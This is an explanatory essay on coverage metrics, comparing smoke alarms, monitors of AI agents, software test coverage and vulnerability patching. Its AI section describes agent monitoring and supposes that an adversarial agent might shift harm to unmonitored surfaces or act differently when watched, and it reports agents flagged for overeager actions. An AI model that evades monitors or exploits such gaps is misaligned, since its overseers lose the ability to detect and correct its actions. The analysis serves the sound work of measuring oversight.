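# Coverage metrics for AI agent safety: what they measure and what they reward inside firms

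## What does a coverage metric count?

A coverage metric is the percentage of some population that passes through a safety check. Software engineers compute the percentage of a program's lines that their tests run. Security teams compute the percentage of vulnerabilities they have patched, and banks the percentage of payments they screen. AI companies now track such figures for AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through tools, such as running code or changing files. The figure is easy to compute and to follow from one quarter to the next. What the percentage counts, and a good deal that it leaves out, determine whether a rise is progress on safety or only looks like it.

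### The terms, using smoke alarms

A control is any check meant to prevent, detect or stop harm, such as a test, a patch, a reviewer or an automated monitor. Coverage is the share of a stated population (the denominator) that passes through a control, so anything left out of that population cannot lower the figure.

A smoke alarm is a control, and its measured coverage depends on whether "has an alarm" means having one installed or having one that works. Interviewers for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) went door to door and tested the alarms in 985 homes. CPSC's *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024) reports that 98.6% of households have a smoke alarm, but only 84% have at least one working alarm, counting smoke and carbon monoxide alarms together.

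Both of those percentages are shares of households, and coverage looks lower when measured as a share of fires. Ahrens (2019), in *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, estimated from fire department data for 2012 to 2016 that alarms were present in 74% of reported home fires, although telephone surveys since 2000 had put household coverage at 96% or 97%. Homes without alarms accounted for 40% of the deaths. (OCFA, the fire authority of Orange County, California, cites a 2024 figure of about 43%.) Part of the gap between household coverage and these figures comes from the surveys, which missed people without telephones and probably drew some answers that respondents thought were the proper ones; one estimate that Ahrens cites lowers household coverage to 92%. Working alarms also contribute to the gap by preventing deaths in homes that have them, which raises the share of deaths in homes that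 don't. Even so, the few households without alarms account for a large share of the deaths.

A surface is a distinct place where harm could arise, such as a room in a house. A household survey counts a home with a single hallway alarm as covered, but in one set of tests that Ahrens describes, so little smoke escaped through closed doors that alarms in hallways and adjacent rooms did not detect it.

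Recall is the share of harmful items reaching a control that the control detects. In fires large enough to set off a smoke alarm, the alarms operated 88% of the time (94% for hardwired alarms and 81% for battery-only ones). The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a control flags. For smoke alarms, most false positives come from cooking, and they can reduce coverage because people disconnect alarms that annoy them. Detection is also not enough on its own. In 11% to 12% of dwelling fires in England, an alarm sounded but was not what alerted anyone. Usually a person had noticed the fire first, but in about a fifth of these cases nobody was within earshot, and in 13% the occupants did not respond.

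### An AI agent, and the unit of counting

Suppose a company lets agents write code on its internal systems. Each task leaves a transcript, the record of what the agent saw, reasoned and did. The control is an automated monitor, itself an AI model, that reads transcripts and passes suspicious ones to a human reviewer. Internal coding is one surface. Others include model evaluations, in which the company tests what a new model can do, and the access it gives to contractors. If the company counts only coding transcripts, the denominator excludes the other surfaces. Such omissions can be large. Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on about 133 million exchanges on its human feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

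Even when the denominator includes every surface, the company still has to choose which unit to count. Suppose its agents run 1,000 sessions in a day. In 900 of them, an engineer asks for something small, and each session produces one transcript, 10 actions and 20,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes, often words or parts of words). In the other 100, the agent works for hours and starts helper agents, and each session produces 20 transcripts, 1,000 actions and 3 million tokens. The monitor reads everything in the short sessions and nothing in the long ones.

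| Unit | Monitored | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | 900 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Transcript | 900 | 2,900 | 31% |
| Action | 9,000 | 109,000 | 8% |
| Token | 18 million | 318 million | 6% |

All four figures correctly describe the same day. If the monitor read only the long sessions instead, coverage would be 10% by session and 94% by token.

Coverage also depends on how the metric counts partly read sessions. Suppose the monitor also starts reading the lead agent's transcript in each long session, but none of the helpers'. If a session counts as covered when one transcript is read, session coverage rises from 90% to 100%, while transcript coverage rises only from 31% to 34%.

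No unit suits every purpose. Agents do harm mostly through actions, which is a reason to count actions. But most actions are trivial, like opening a file, and a theft spread over forty innocent-looking steps may be visible only to a monitor that reads the whole transcript. Readers can hardly interpret a coverage percentage without knowing the unit and the rule for when a unit counts as covered.

### Coverage, recall and time-to-response

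Google DeepMind treats its internal AI agents as possible insider threats, like rogue employees who already have access to the office. In *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (June 2026) wrote that the laboratory constantly measures coverage, which is how much of the agents' "traffic" the monitors see; recall, which is the share of "misaligned behaviors" they catch; and time-to-response, which is how long a reaction takes. Shah and Flynn don't give a unit for "traffic", so the coverage figure could correspond to any row of the table above.

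Coverage, recall and time-to-response are different kinds of quantity. A firm can calculate coverage from its logs, which record how many transcripts its agents produced and how many went to the monitor. It has to estimate recall, because it doesn't know how many harmful behaviours the monitor missed. It can do this with planted tests, which are known harmful examples that staff insert to see whether the control detects them. Time-to-response is a duration, and it means little unless it is compared with how fast the harm happens. Reading a transcript the next morning is soon enough if an agent made a clumsy edit that an engineer can undo, but too late if it wiped data that nobody backed up.

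DeepMind's plan follows that logic. Shah and Flynn accept delayed review for low-risk, reversible actions and call for real-time blocking of high-risk ones, such as major cyberattacks. DeepMind's prototype monitor for coding agents works with a delay, and the team has analysed a million coding tasks. The team applied what it learned to a live monitor for another agent, Gemini Spark. This monitor allows a real-time response to problems like unintentional data deletion.

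The three can also conflict. A firm could replace a slow, careful monitor with a cheap one that scans everything immediately but detects little. Coverage would rise and time-to-response would fall, but the firm would catch less than before.

DeepMind's wording leaves unclear whether "misaligned behaviors" means all of them, anywhere in the company. If it does, an unmonitored surface already lowers recall, and multiplying recall by coverage would count the same gap twice. Restricting recall to the harmful items that reach the control avoids this.

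### From coverage to risk

On that definition, the pieces combine into a simple formula. Expected harm is the probability of each possible harm times its severity, added up. Let R be the share of expected harm that the controls remove:

**R = sum over surfaces of h × c × r × s**

Here h is the surface's share of the expected harm that would occur with no controls, c is its coverage, r is the control's recall there, and s is the share of detections that someone acts on in time. The formula accounts for where harm arises, whether it reaches the control, whether the control detects it, and whether someone responds in time. The residual risk, as a share of the starting risk, is 1 − R.

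Public health has used a product like this since the early 2000s, when researchers grew dissatisfied with counting how many people used a service. *Effective coverage as a new approach to health system performance assessment*, a review of that work, gives the formula as EC = (U/N) × Q, where N is the number of people who need an intervention, U is the number of those who use it, and Q is the share of the possible health gain that it delivers. In an example from *Effective Coverage of Maternal and Newborn Health Services in Sub-Saharan Africa*, every pregnant woman makes the recommended visits but the care scores 50% on quality, so effective coverage is 50%. *Recommendations for Using Health Service Coverage Cascades to Measure Effective Coverage* reports that a group convened by the World Health Organization and UNICEF later recommended describing the measure step by step, as a cascade. This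 shows at which step the benefit is lost.

Now suppose a firm's agents generate 99% of their traffic in coding and 1% in evaluations, and each surface carries half the expected harm. The monitor reads all of the coding traffic with a recall of 0.6, and reviewers act on every detection in time. It reads none of the evaluations. Then

R = (0.5 × 1 × 0.6 × 1) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.30

The firm has 99% coverage, but its risk has fallen by only 30%. Of the remaining 70%, 20 points come from coding risk that the monitor misses and 50 come from evaluations. Risk-weighted coverage, which weights each surface by its share of expected harm instead of its volume, is 50%, which at least shows that something large is missing.

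Small changes to the example show that coverage is only loosely related to R. Extending the monitor to evaluations, with the same recall and response, would raise coverage by one percentage point and double R from 30% to 60%. A perfect monitor on coding alone would raise R to at most 50%. A firm that monitored only evaluations, again with recall 0.6, would report 1% coverage and achieve the same 30% reduction as in the original example.

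The contrast depends heavily on h. If evaluations accounted for 5% of the expected harm instead of half, R would be 57%, and the 99% figure would mislead mainly by leaving out recall. Nobody observes h directly, so it is a judgement, and people in the same firm may well disagree about it.

The formula makes other assumptions:

- Harm is spread evenly within a surface. If the monitor reads 80% of coding transcripts but skips the longest, and the longest are the most dangerous, then c = 0.8 is too generous.
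- The control catches severe harms as often as mild ones. Otherwise r has to weight detections by severity.
- A timely response removes the whole harm and a late one removes none of it.
- Where several controls watch one surface, r is their combined recall. Adding their separate contributions would count some detections twice.
- Controls neither deter harm nor cause it. Deterrence would make R too low. False positives do not appear at all, except through s, when they use up the time that reviewers need for real cases.
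- Harm does not move to uncovered surfaces.

This last assumption is the most likely to fail against an adversary. Suppose that half of the coding harm in the example shifts to evaluations, where no monitor runs. Coding then accounts for a quarter of the total harm, and R drops from 30% to 15% while coverage stays at 99%. There is no reason to expect accidents to shift this way, and Shah and Flynn report that most of the events their system flagged came from agents misreading a task or being overeager. This is somewhat reassuring, but a monitor's flags are weak evidence about agents that avoid the monitor, and Shah and Flynn also plan for models that know when someone is watching.

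### Coverage among other security measures

Information security has a similar classification of measures. *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-55, distinguishes four types. The right-hand column below applies them to agent monitoring.

| Type | What it examines | Example from the guide | For AI agents |
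|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Progress in putting controls in place | Percentage of systems with up-to-date patches | Coverage |
| Effectiveness | How well the controls work | Change over five years in the percentage of incidents due to badly configured access controls | Recall |
| Efficiency | How timely the controls are | Mean response time compared with the cost of the incident | Time-to-response |
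| Impact | Effects on the organisation's mission | Known costs of breaches at industry peers | Losses from agent incidents |

"Efficiency" here means speed; the guide puts value for money under impact. R has no row of its own. It multiplies an implementation measure, an effectiveness measure and a measure of timeliness. The result estimates in advance something that impact measures record only after losses occur.

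Coverage, then, is an implementation measure. Schroeder and colleagues say organisations never fully retire these measures, because they record what exists and what needs work. The guide recommends broadening attention and resources to the other three types once the controls are in place. To separate the total risk from the part the organisation currently measures, it also recommends documenting the scope of every measure, which for a coverage figure amounts to publishing the denominator.

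According to the guide, good numbers can come from poor tests. Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails to see who falls for them, and a badly designed email can produce a better success rate while revealing less about how staff would handle a convincing one. Incentives make this worse. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, states that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In the example above, a team with a coverage target would earn 99 points from coding and one from evaluations. Economists study this kind of imbalance in models of effort.

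## Do tests that run more of the code catch more faults?

Software engineers have measured coverage for decades, and they can check it against results by planting faults in a program and counting how many the tests find. Their experiments indicate that low coverage is a good warning sign, since tests cannot catch a fault in code they never run, but that high coverage is much weaker evidence of safety. Tests built only to raise coverage can catch fewer faults than random tests.

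### A test that runs everything and checks nothing

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that its tests run. Branch coverage is the share of branches they take, where each "if" has two branches, one for yes and one for no. Suppose a library charges $2 for every day a book is late, after a free first week. The programmer forgets to subtract the free week:

```python
def late_fee(days):
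    fee = 0
    if days > 7:
        fee = days * 2
    return fee

def test_late_fee():
    late_fee(10)
```

A book ten days late should cost $6, but the function returns $20. The test runs every statement, so statement coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is 50%, because the test doesn't include a book returned within the free week. Adding the call `late_fee(3)` raises branch coverage to 100%, and the test still passes. It doesn't compare the fee with the right answer, so it can fail only if the program crashes. Adding `assert late_fee(10) == 6` exposes the fault without changing either coverage figure.

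This happens in real companies. Roseberry (2012), a tester at Microsoft, collected reports that showed 100% coverage from tests that were entirely useless.

In testing, an oracle is the means of deciding whether a result is right. An oracle for crashes is trivial to build, but one for full correctness can be very hard. *Coverage and Its Discontents* (Groce, Alipour and Gopinath, 2014) gives the example of a file system, which is easiest to test against another file system that already works. In the formula above, running a line contributes to coverage, but recall depends heavily on the oracle. An AI monitor that opened every transcript and flagged nothing would have the same defect as the test without an assertion.

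### Planting faults to score the tests

Nobody knows how many faults a program still contains, so researchers usually plant some. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests catch.

Suppose the programmer corrects the late fee to `(days - 7) * 2`. One test calls the function with 10 days and 3 days and checks nothing. A second test makes the same two calls and checks that the fees are $6 and $0.

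| Planted change | Test without checks | Test with checks |
|---|---|---|
| `* 2` becomes `+ 2` | Missed | Caught |
| `days - 7` becomes `days + 7` | Missed | Caught |
| `days > 7` becomes `days > 8` | Missed | Missed |
| **Mutation score** | **0%** | **67%** |
| **Statement and branch coverage** | **100%** | **100%** |

Only a test with a book exactly eight days late catches the third mutant. A fourth mutant, which changes `days > 7` to `days >= 7`, would not change any fee, because a book seven days late costs nothing either way. Testers leave such "equivalent" mutants out of the score. Finding them by hand is slow, so large studies often assume that any mutant the full set of tests misses is equivalent. This also leaves out some mutants that do change the program's behavior but that the tests failed to catch.

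### Holding the number of tests fixed

As a set of tests (a test suite) grows, it usually runs more code and catches more faults. A link between coverage and fault detection could therefore come from size alone. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tried to separate the effect of coverage from that of size. They took five large Java programs, the biggest with about 724,000 lines, and made 31,000 suites by drawing random subsets of the developers' tests. They drew 1,000 subsets of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on, then measured each suite's coverage and the mutants it caught.

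Their measure of correlation, Kendall's τ, compares suites two at a time. At τ = 1, the suite with more coverage always catches more mutants, and at τ = 0, coverage doesn't help pick the better one. Even modest values can be useful. Groce and colleagues note that at τ = 0.3, the suite with more coverage is about twice as likely to be the better one as the worse one.

τ for statement coverage was between 0.81 and 0.95 when suites of all sizes were pooled, and always lower among suites of equal size. It dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, and from above 0.8 to about zero for Joda Time, which handles dates. Stricter kinds of coverage did no better than statement coverage.

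Inozemtseva and Holmes also calculated the share of mutants each suite caught among those in the lines it ran. This is recall, as defined above, and the ordinary mutation score is roughly coverage multiplied by recall. When suite size was held fixed, coverage generally had a moderate correlation with the ordinary score but only a low one with recall. So suites that ran more code reached more faults but were hardly better at catching the ones they reached. In the database program HSQLDB, recall fell as coverage rose even before any adjustment for size (τ = −0.35), because the high-coverage suites included tests that ran a lot of code and caught few of the mutants in it.

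Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested parts of a program but should not be used as a quality target. However, their test suites rarely reached very high coverage, and some earlier studies had found a benefit only at that level.

### Comparing projects instead of suites

At the same conference, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014) reported what looks like the opposite result in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*. They argued that developers seldom choose between test suites for one program. Developers have one suite and want to know if it is good enough. So the team compared projects, using 232 suites that came with open-source Java programs and 217 generated by a tool.

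Statement coverage predicted the mutation score very well for the developers' suites, with an R² (the share of variation the prediction accounts for) of 0.94, and fairly well for the generated ones, at 0.72. The regression line was forced through zero, which tends to inflate R², but Kendall's τ, which does not depend on that choice, was also high for the developers' suites, at 0.82. On average, the tests in a project with 50% statement coverage caught about 44% of its mutants. Accounting for program size or complexity did not improve the prediction.

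Much of this can be reconciled with Inozemtseva and Holmes, because coverage is a good guide to how many faults tests catch when it varies a lot, but a poor one when most of the variation is in recall. A project with 20% coverage and a recall of 0.8 would catch 16% of its mutants (0.2 × 0.8), while one with 90% coverage and a recall of 0.6 would catch 54%, so the project with higher coverage is better tested despite its lower recall. But if two suites of equal size for a single program had 80% and 82% coverage, with recalls of 0.7 and 0.6, they would catch 56% and 49% of the mutants, and the suite with higher coverage would catch fewer.

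The high R² also calls for caution because of how mutants are made. Mutation tools scatter their changes fairly evenly, so the number of mutants in a piece of code closely follows its number of statements. If tests caught every mutant they ran, the mutation score would closely match statement coverage. Real faults don't follow the amount of code in this way, and Groce and colleagues warn that coverage may track mutants better than it tracks real faults. (Gopinath and Groce helped write both papers, so the warning partly concerns their own evidence.) In the formula for risk reduction above, scoring by mutants amounts to assuming that each surface's share of the harm equals its share of the volume, which would be a large assumption for AI agents.

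### Is it fair to hold size fixed?

Holmes and Gopinath, who had been on opposite sides in 2014, later worked together on *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). They and their co-authors object to comparing random suites of equal size, because developers don't set out to write a certain number of tests. A developer might see that no test runs a particular function, write one that does, and catch a fault. Coverage helped by prompting the extra test, so holding size fixed removes part of the benefit that the study is meant to measure.

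Chen and colleagues also point out that even a perfect relationship between coverage and fault detection produces a small correlation if almost every suite catches a given fault, or almost none does. For one fault in their data, 23 of the 6,068 tests in the pool could catch it. Suites made from a random tenth of the pool caught it 91% of the time, which capped the possible correlation at 0.56. This problem mainly affects studies that record a single fault as caught or missed. It affects Inozemtseva and Holmes less because they scored suites on thousands of mutants.

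Chen and colleagues ran their own comparison on 231 real faults from Java programs. They built suites by adding a randomly chosen test only if it ran code that the suite had not yet run, and compared these with random suites of the same size. The coverage-guided suites were more likely to catch the fault. They also did at least as well as suites built by adding tests that detected new mutants, until no uncovered code was left. After that, coverage could no longer help select tests, while undetected mutants still led to useful ones. Using coverage first and then mutants worked best throughout.

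This is good evidence that coverage helps engineers decide what to test next, but it is less reassuring for someone reading a finished coverage report. When Chen and colleagues cut down test suites that had caught a fault while keeping coverage the same, the smaller suites were substantially less likely to catch it. Suites cut down to keep the same mutation score mostly still caught it. A company could therefore cut its tests, catch fewer faults and still report the same coverage.

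Whether to hold the size of the test suite fixed depends on the decision. An engineer who wants to know if more tests will help should let the suite grow. A manager comparing two teams that spend the same on testing should hold spending fixed, in which case a difference in coverage is weaker evidence that one team's tests catch more faults. The same issue affects code review coverage, the share of code changes that a second engineer reads, because reviewers' time is limited.

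### Bugs that users report

Companies care about the faults that reach their users. Mockus, Nagappan and Dinh-Trong (2009) studied these faults, rather than planted ones, in two industrial products, Windows Vista and a call-centre reporting system from Avaya. In both, code with higher coverage had fewer problems in the field, after an adjustment for the number of changes made to it before release.

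The adjustment matters because, without it, higher coverage went with fewer defects at Avaya but more at Microsoft. Kochhar, Lo and colleagues (2017) therefore read the same study as inconclusive in *Code coverage and postrelease defects*. One plausible explanation is that engineers test most heavily where they expect trouble. Code that changes a lot gets both more tests and more bugs, so a plain correlation makes the tests look useless or even harmful.

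Kochhar and colleagues examined 100 open-source Java projects whose test coverage ranged from 0.1% to 93%. They found practically no relationship between a project's coverage and the number of bugs reported after release (a rank correlation of −0.059, which could easily be due to chance). When they divided the number of bugs by lines of code, the correlation became slightly positive but was still not significant. The correlation was also close to zero among individual files.

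That result is disappointing for coverage, but bug reports are an imperfect measure. A popular project has more people to find its bugs and may also have more contributors writing tests, so the extra bug reports could hide a real benefit of coverage. The result for files is weaker still. Even in the worst coverage band, files averaged 0.031 bugs each, so nearly all files had no bugs for coverage to predict.

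Comparing parts of one product avoids some of these problems. *Impact of Coverage on Bug Density* (2017) compares parts of SAP HANA, a large commercial database system. In 70 of 72 periods, the covered code had fewer bugs than it would have if bugs were spread evenly. Engineers still chose which code to cover, and if they began with the easy parts, those parts might have had fewer bugs anyway. *Effect of Test Completeness and Redundancy Measurement on Post Release Failures*, by Gergely, Beszédes and colleagues, describes a company that raised the share of procedures its tests call from 36% to almost 100%. Failures in the first five weeks after release halved. There was only one company and no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much of the drop came from the tests.

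Based on the field studies, higher coverage probably has a modest benefit, at least within a product, but there is no reliable estimate of its size. There is clearer evidence on testing effort, which Mockus and colleagues found grew exponentially with coverage. Field problems fell only linearly, according to the passage quoted in lecture slides from Colorado State University (2020). The last few points of coverage therefore take the most effort and prevent no more field problems than earlier points.

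### When coverage is the target

The studies so far measured the coverage of tests that developers had mostly written for reasons other than raising coverage. Developers write tests differently when they have a coverage target. This matters in practice because Google gives its engineers coverage thresholds, and US aviation rules require a strict form of coverage for the most critical flight software.

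The closest experiment used a software tool in place of engineers. *On the Danger of Coverage Directed Test Case Generation* (Staats, Gay and colleagues, 2012) compared tests that the tool generated solely to reach coverage with random tests. The larger follow-up, *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (Gay, Staats and colleagues), used seven systems: four from aircraft cockpits, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking, and two parts of a medical infusion pump. For each uncovered branch, the tool searched for an input that would reach it. The team then matched each generated suite with a random suite of equal size and ran both against up to 250 mutants per system.

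The table gives the results for branch coverage when tests check only the system's outputs, as they usually do. The second coverage column shows how much a pool of 1,000 random tests could reach.

| System | Branches covered by generated tests | Branches covered by random pool | Mutants caught by generated tests | Mutants caught by random tests of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 100% | 100% | 34% | 58% |
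| Flight guidance, vertical | 100% | 100% | 31% | 41% |
| Cockpit display, part 1 | 100% | 100% | 13% | 32% |
| Cockpit display, part 2 | 100% | 100% | 48% | 71% |
| Shuttle docking | 98% | 58% | 20% | 2% |
| Infusion pump, manager | 92% | 63% | 26% | 9% |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 92% | 69% | 36% | 15% |

On all four cockpit systems, the generated tests had perfect branch coverage but caught fewer mutants than random tests did, with 59% fewer on the first part of the cockpit display. Aiming for coverage helped on the other three systems, where random inputs could not reach much of the code. There, the generated tests caught far more mutants than random tests did, although they still missed most of them.

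*Moving the Goalposts*, by Gay, Staats and colleagues, explains what goes wrong elsewhere. The tool takes the shortest route to a branch, changing a few inputs, leaving the rest at their defaults, and stopping once the branch has run. A fault on that branch may well produce a wrong value inside the program, but the test often ends before the error reaches an output, or a later step hides it.

The experiment supports this explanation. When the tests checked every internal variable as well as the outputs, the largest deficit on the cockpit systems shrank from 59% to 15%. Checking everything is often impractical, because somebody has to specify the right value for every variable. An easier remedy was to use a stricter metric, which counts a condition as covered only if its effect reaches something the test checks. Tests generated for that metric caught 6% to 26% more mutants than random tests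 on the cockpit systems when only the outputs were checked.

Coverage also did better as a supplement to random testing than as a target for generating tests. Gay and colleagues generated random tests, then kept a subset with the same coverage as the whole pool. On the lateral flight guidance system, this subset caught 81% of the mutants, while the tests generated to reach coverage caught 34%, though both had 100% branch coverage. Some of the gap comes from the number of tests, since random suites of the same sizes caught 78% and 58%, respectively.

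Results for the infusion pump's manager software suggest that tests that catch more mutants may not catch more real faults. The generated tests caught 26% of the mutants, compared with 9% for the random ones. Gay and colleagues also had a version of the software with real faults, on which only 6% of the generated tests failed, compared with 32% of the random ones. The share of failing tests is a cruder measure than the share of faults caught, but the reversal has a plausible cause. The real faults appeared only after particular sequences of events, and most of the generated tests lasted just one or two steps.

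A tool that optimizes only for coverage is close to a worst case. Engineers usually also want their program to work, and most would be embarrassed to submit the library test above. How far a coverage target leads engineers to behave like the tool depends on what else their employer rewards.

### AI-written tests and neuron coverage

Test-writing tools have become much better at reaching coverage. Gay writes in *Generating Effective Test Suites by Combining Coverage Criteria* that tests from an earlier generation of these tools were still often poor at detecting faults. Language models could do better, because they can work out what a program is supposed to do from its names and comments, and write checks to match.

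*Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (Huang et al., 2025) reports a similar gap on easy problems. Averaged over many language models, the models' tests ran about 92% of statements in an older benchmark of short programming puzzles but caught about 50% of mutants. On more complicated functions from real projects, they ran about 45% of statements and caught about 40% of mutants. Models have improved greatly since then, so these levels are probably out of date, but the puzzle results still show that tests can run nearly all of the code and miss about half of the mutants.

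Mutation testing measures whether tests detect changes to the current program, so someone still has to check that the program is correct. A model might run the faulty late-fee function, get $20 and write `assert late_fee(10) == 20`. That test catches many mutants, because most changes to the formula alter the $20. But it also treats the wrong fee as correct, so it will fail as soon as somebody fixes the function.

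For neural networks, ordinary code coverage is nearly meaningless, since a single input usually runs all of the code. *DeepXplore* (Pei and colleagues, 2017) proposed neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's neurons (its small computing units) whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. It became a popular target for generating tests, but *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2020) found that increasing neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural test inputs. The analogy with code coverage is weak. A test cannot reveal a fault in a line it never runs, but a network's mistakes usually arise from many neurons acting together, so tests can activate every neuron without producing the combination that causes a mistake.

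## Does patching more vulnerabilities prevent more break-ins?

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to break in. Firms usually fix one by installing a patch from the software's maker. They know of far more vulnerabilities than they have time to fix, but attackers use only a small share of them. Patching more prevents break-ins if the firm fixes the vulnerabilities that attackers use, and fixes them in time. A firm's patch rate is the share of all known vulnerabilities in its systems that it has fixed. This rate can be high even if the firm has missed the vulnerabilities that attackers use or patched them too late.

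### Two teams

Suppose two teams each look after systems with 1,000 vulnerabilities, and attackers exploit 50 of them. Team A fixes 900, including 35 of the 50. Team B fixes 200, including 45 of the 50.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Patch rate | 90% | 20% |
| Remediation coverage | 70% | 90% |
| Efficiency | 3.9% | 22.5% |
| Exploited vulnerabilities left open | 15 | 5 |

Remediation coverage is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that a team fixes. The Cyentia Institute, a security research firm, calls it "coverage". It is a form of recall, so fixing vulnerabilities that attackers don't exploit cannot raise it. Efficiency is the share of fixed vulnerabilities that attackers exploit, which statisticians call precision.

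Team A does worse than chance, since 900 vulnerabilities picked at random would include about 45 of the 50. That could happen if the team started with whatever was easiest to patch, such as laptops that update themselves, and left unpatched the old internet-facing servers it was reluctant to restart.

A big advantage of the patch rate is that a firm can calculate it today. The firm can calculate remediation coverage only after attackers have exploited vulnerabilities, and only for the attacks that someone noticed.

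### What counts as exploited?

Many firms patch by severity. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates each vulnerability from 0 to 10, and a common rule is to fix everything rated 7 or more. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction* applied this rule to about 95,000 published vulnerabilities. The rule would have achieved remediation coverage of 53% and efficiency of 32%, only modestly better than the roughly 39% and 23% from picking the same number at random.

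Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 2* examined which vulnerabilities more than 500 organisations had fixed. Their remediation coverage was 70%. Their efficiency was 16% according to the summary, but about 18% according to the counts in the body. Random patching would have had an efficiency of about 16%. The counts also imply that the organisations patched about 60% of the vulnerabilities, so choosing what to patch raised remediation coverage from the 60% expected by chance to 70%.

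The efficiency measure may be a little unfair to the firms, because about half of all patches fix two or more vulnerabilities. A firm that installs a patch to fix a dangerous vulnerability scores lower on efficiency if the patch also fixes harmless ones. Kenna Security, which commissioned both studies and supplied the data, also sells software for deciding what to patch. The 53% and 70% are not directly comparable, because the first study counted each vulnerability once and the second counted it once for every machine that had it.

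A larger problem is that both studies counted a vulnerability as "exploited" if it had either recorded attacks or published exploit code, meaning code that shows how an attack would work. In the first study, 23% of vulnerabilities met this definition, but fewer than 2% of all vulnerabilities had recorded attacks. More than nine in ten of the "exploited" vulnerabilities therefore had no known attacks against a real target.

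Later work counted only attacks. *Improving vulnerability remediation through better exploit prediction* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2020) used attacks recorded on corporate networks and by other sensors. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs and Roytman) counted attacks in the 12 months after a vulnerability was published. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) counted attempted attacks in December 2022. The table shows how the rule of fixing everything rated 7 or more performs under each definition.

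| Source | "Exploited" means | Share exploited | Share the rule fixes | Remediation coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyentia Institute | Exploit code or attacks | 23% | 39% | 53% | 32% |
| Jacobs and colleagues, 2020 | Attacks | 5.5% | 46% | 74% | 9% |
| Jacobs and Roytman | Attacks within 12 months | 4% | 42% | 63% | 6% |
| Jacobs and colleagues, 2023 | Attempts in one month | 4% | 58% | 82% | about 6% |

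Efficiency falls from 32% to single digits because attacks are much rarer than exploit code, not because the rule has become worse at choosing. Random patching would achieve remediation coverage equal to the share of vulnerabilities fixed, and in every row the rule achieves about 1.4 to 1.6 times that. The 82% in the last row is high mainly because the rule fixes 58% of all vulnerabilities. Remediation coverage needs to be reported with the patch rate, since a firm that fixed everything would score 100% without exercising any judgement. The payment card industry's rule comes close to requiring merchants to fix everything, because it covers all vulnerabilities rated above 4, and about 95% of those in the 2020 data scored 4 or more.

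Relying on published exploit code also misses many attacked vulnerabilities. Only about half of those in the 2020 data had published code, so a firm that waited for code to appear before patching would have ignored the other half.

None of these studies counts break-ins. The 2023 data cover every recorded attempt, including those that failed and those against targets that didn't have the vulnerability. They show what attackers try, which is more useful to know than a severity score but doesn't measure harm.

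### How well do severity scores predict attacks?

*Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (Allodi and Massacci, 2014) borrowed its design from the 1950s research that linked smoking to lung cancer. That research compared smoking rates among lung cancer patients and similar people without the disease. The 2014 paper tested whether high severity scores were more common among vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited than among similar ones they had not.

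Allodi and Massacci described the data in an earlier version, *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (2013). The cases were 1,277 vulnerabilities that the security company Symantec had seen in attacks. They drew the controls from larger databases, including a US government database of about 50,000 vulnerabilities, and sampled them to resemble the cases. Symantec might never see attacks on rare or very old software, so without this matching, a score could appear to predict attacks when it only predicted which attacks Symantec would notice.

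Choosing which vulnerabilities to patch by severity alone reduced the expected risk by only about 3%. The reduction rose to as much as 60% when the choice also took into account whether someone had published exploit code or was selling an exploit on the black market.

Severity did so badly partly because few high-scoring vulnerabilities were attacked. About 3.6% of vulnerabilities rated 6 or more appeared in Symantec's attack data, against 1.3% of those rated lower. A fifth of the attacked vulnerabilities had scores below 6. Very high scores may be more useful. In the 2020 data from Jacobs and colleagues, fixing everything rated 9 or more meant fixing 15% of all vulnerabilities and 49% of the attacked ones, about three times as many attacked vulnerabilities as fixing the same number at random.

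The newest evidence comes from Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026). *Ties at the Top* reconstructs what a security team could have known about each of some 38,000 vulnerabilities, published between March and December 2025, 30 days after its publication. The team could select 5% of them, and the paper counts how many of its choices the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities over the next 180 days. CISA added 40 of the vulnerabilities in total. Selecting by severity caught 5 of these, while random selection would have caught about 2. Selecting by the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model that estimates the chance of an attack in the next 30 days, caught 16. Of the 40, 21 were in neither the severity selection nor the EPSS selection.

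Ranking by severity did badly partly because so many vulnerabilities share a score. Of the 1,919 places on the severity list, 1,678 went to vulnerabilities tied at 9.8, and publication date decided which of them made the list. With other tie-breaking rules, severity could have caught from 3 to 9. Among vulnerabilities published in the first quarter of 2026, severity caught 4 of 11 and EPSS caught 3, but another tie-breaking rule could reverse that difference. EPSS's advantage in 2025 is fairly convincing, but these are small numbers.

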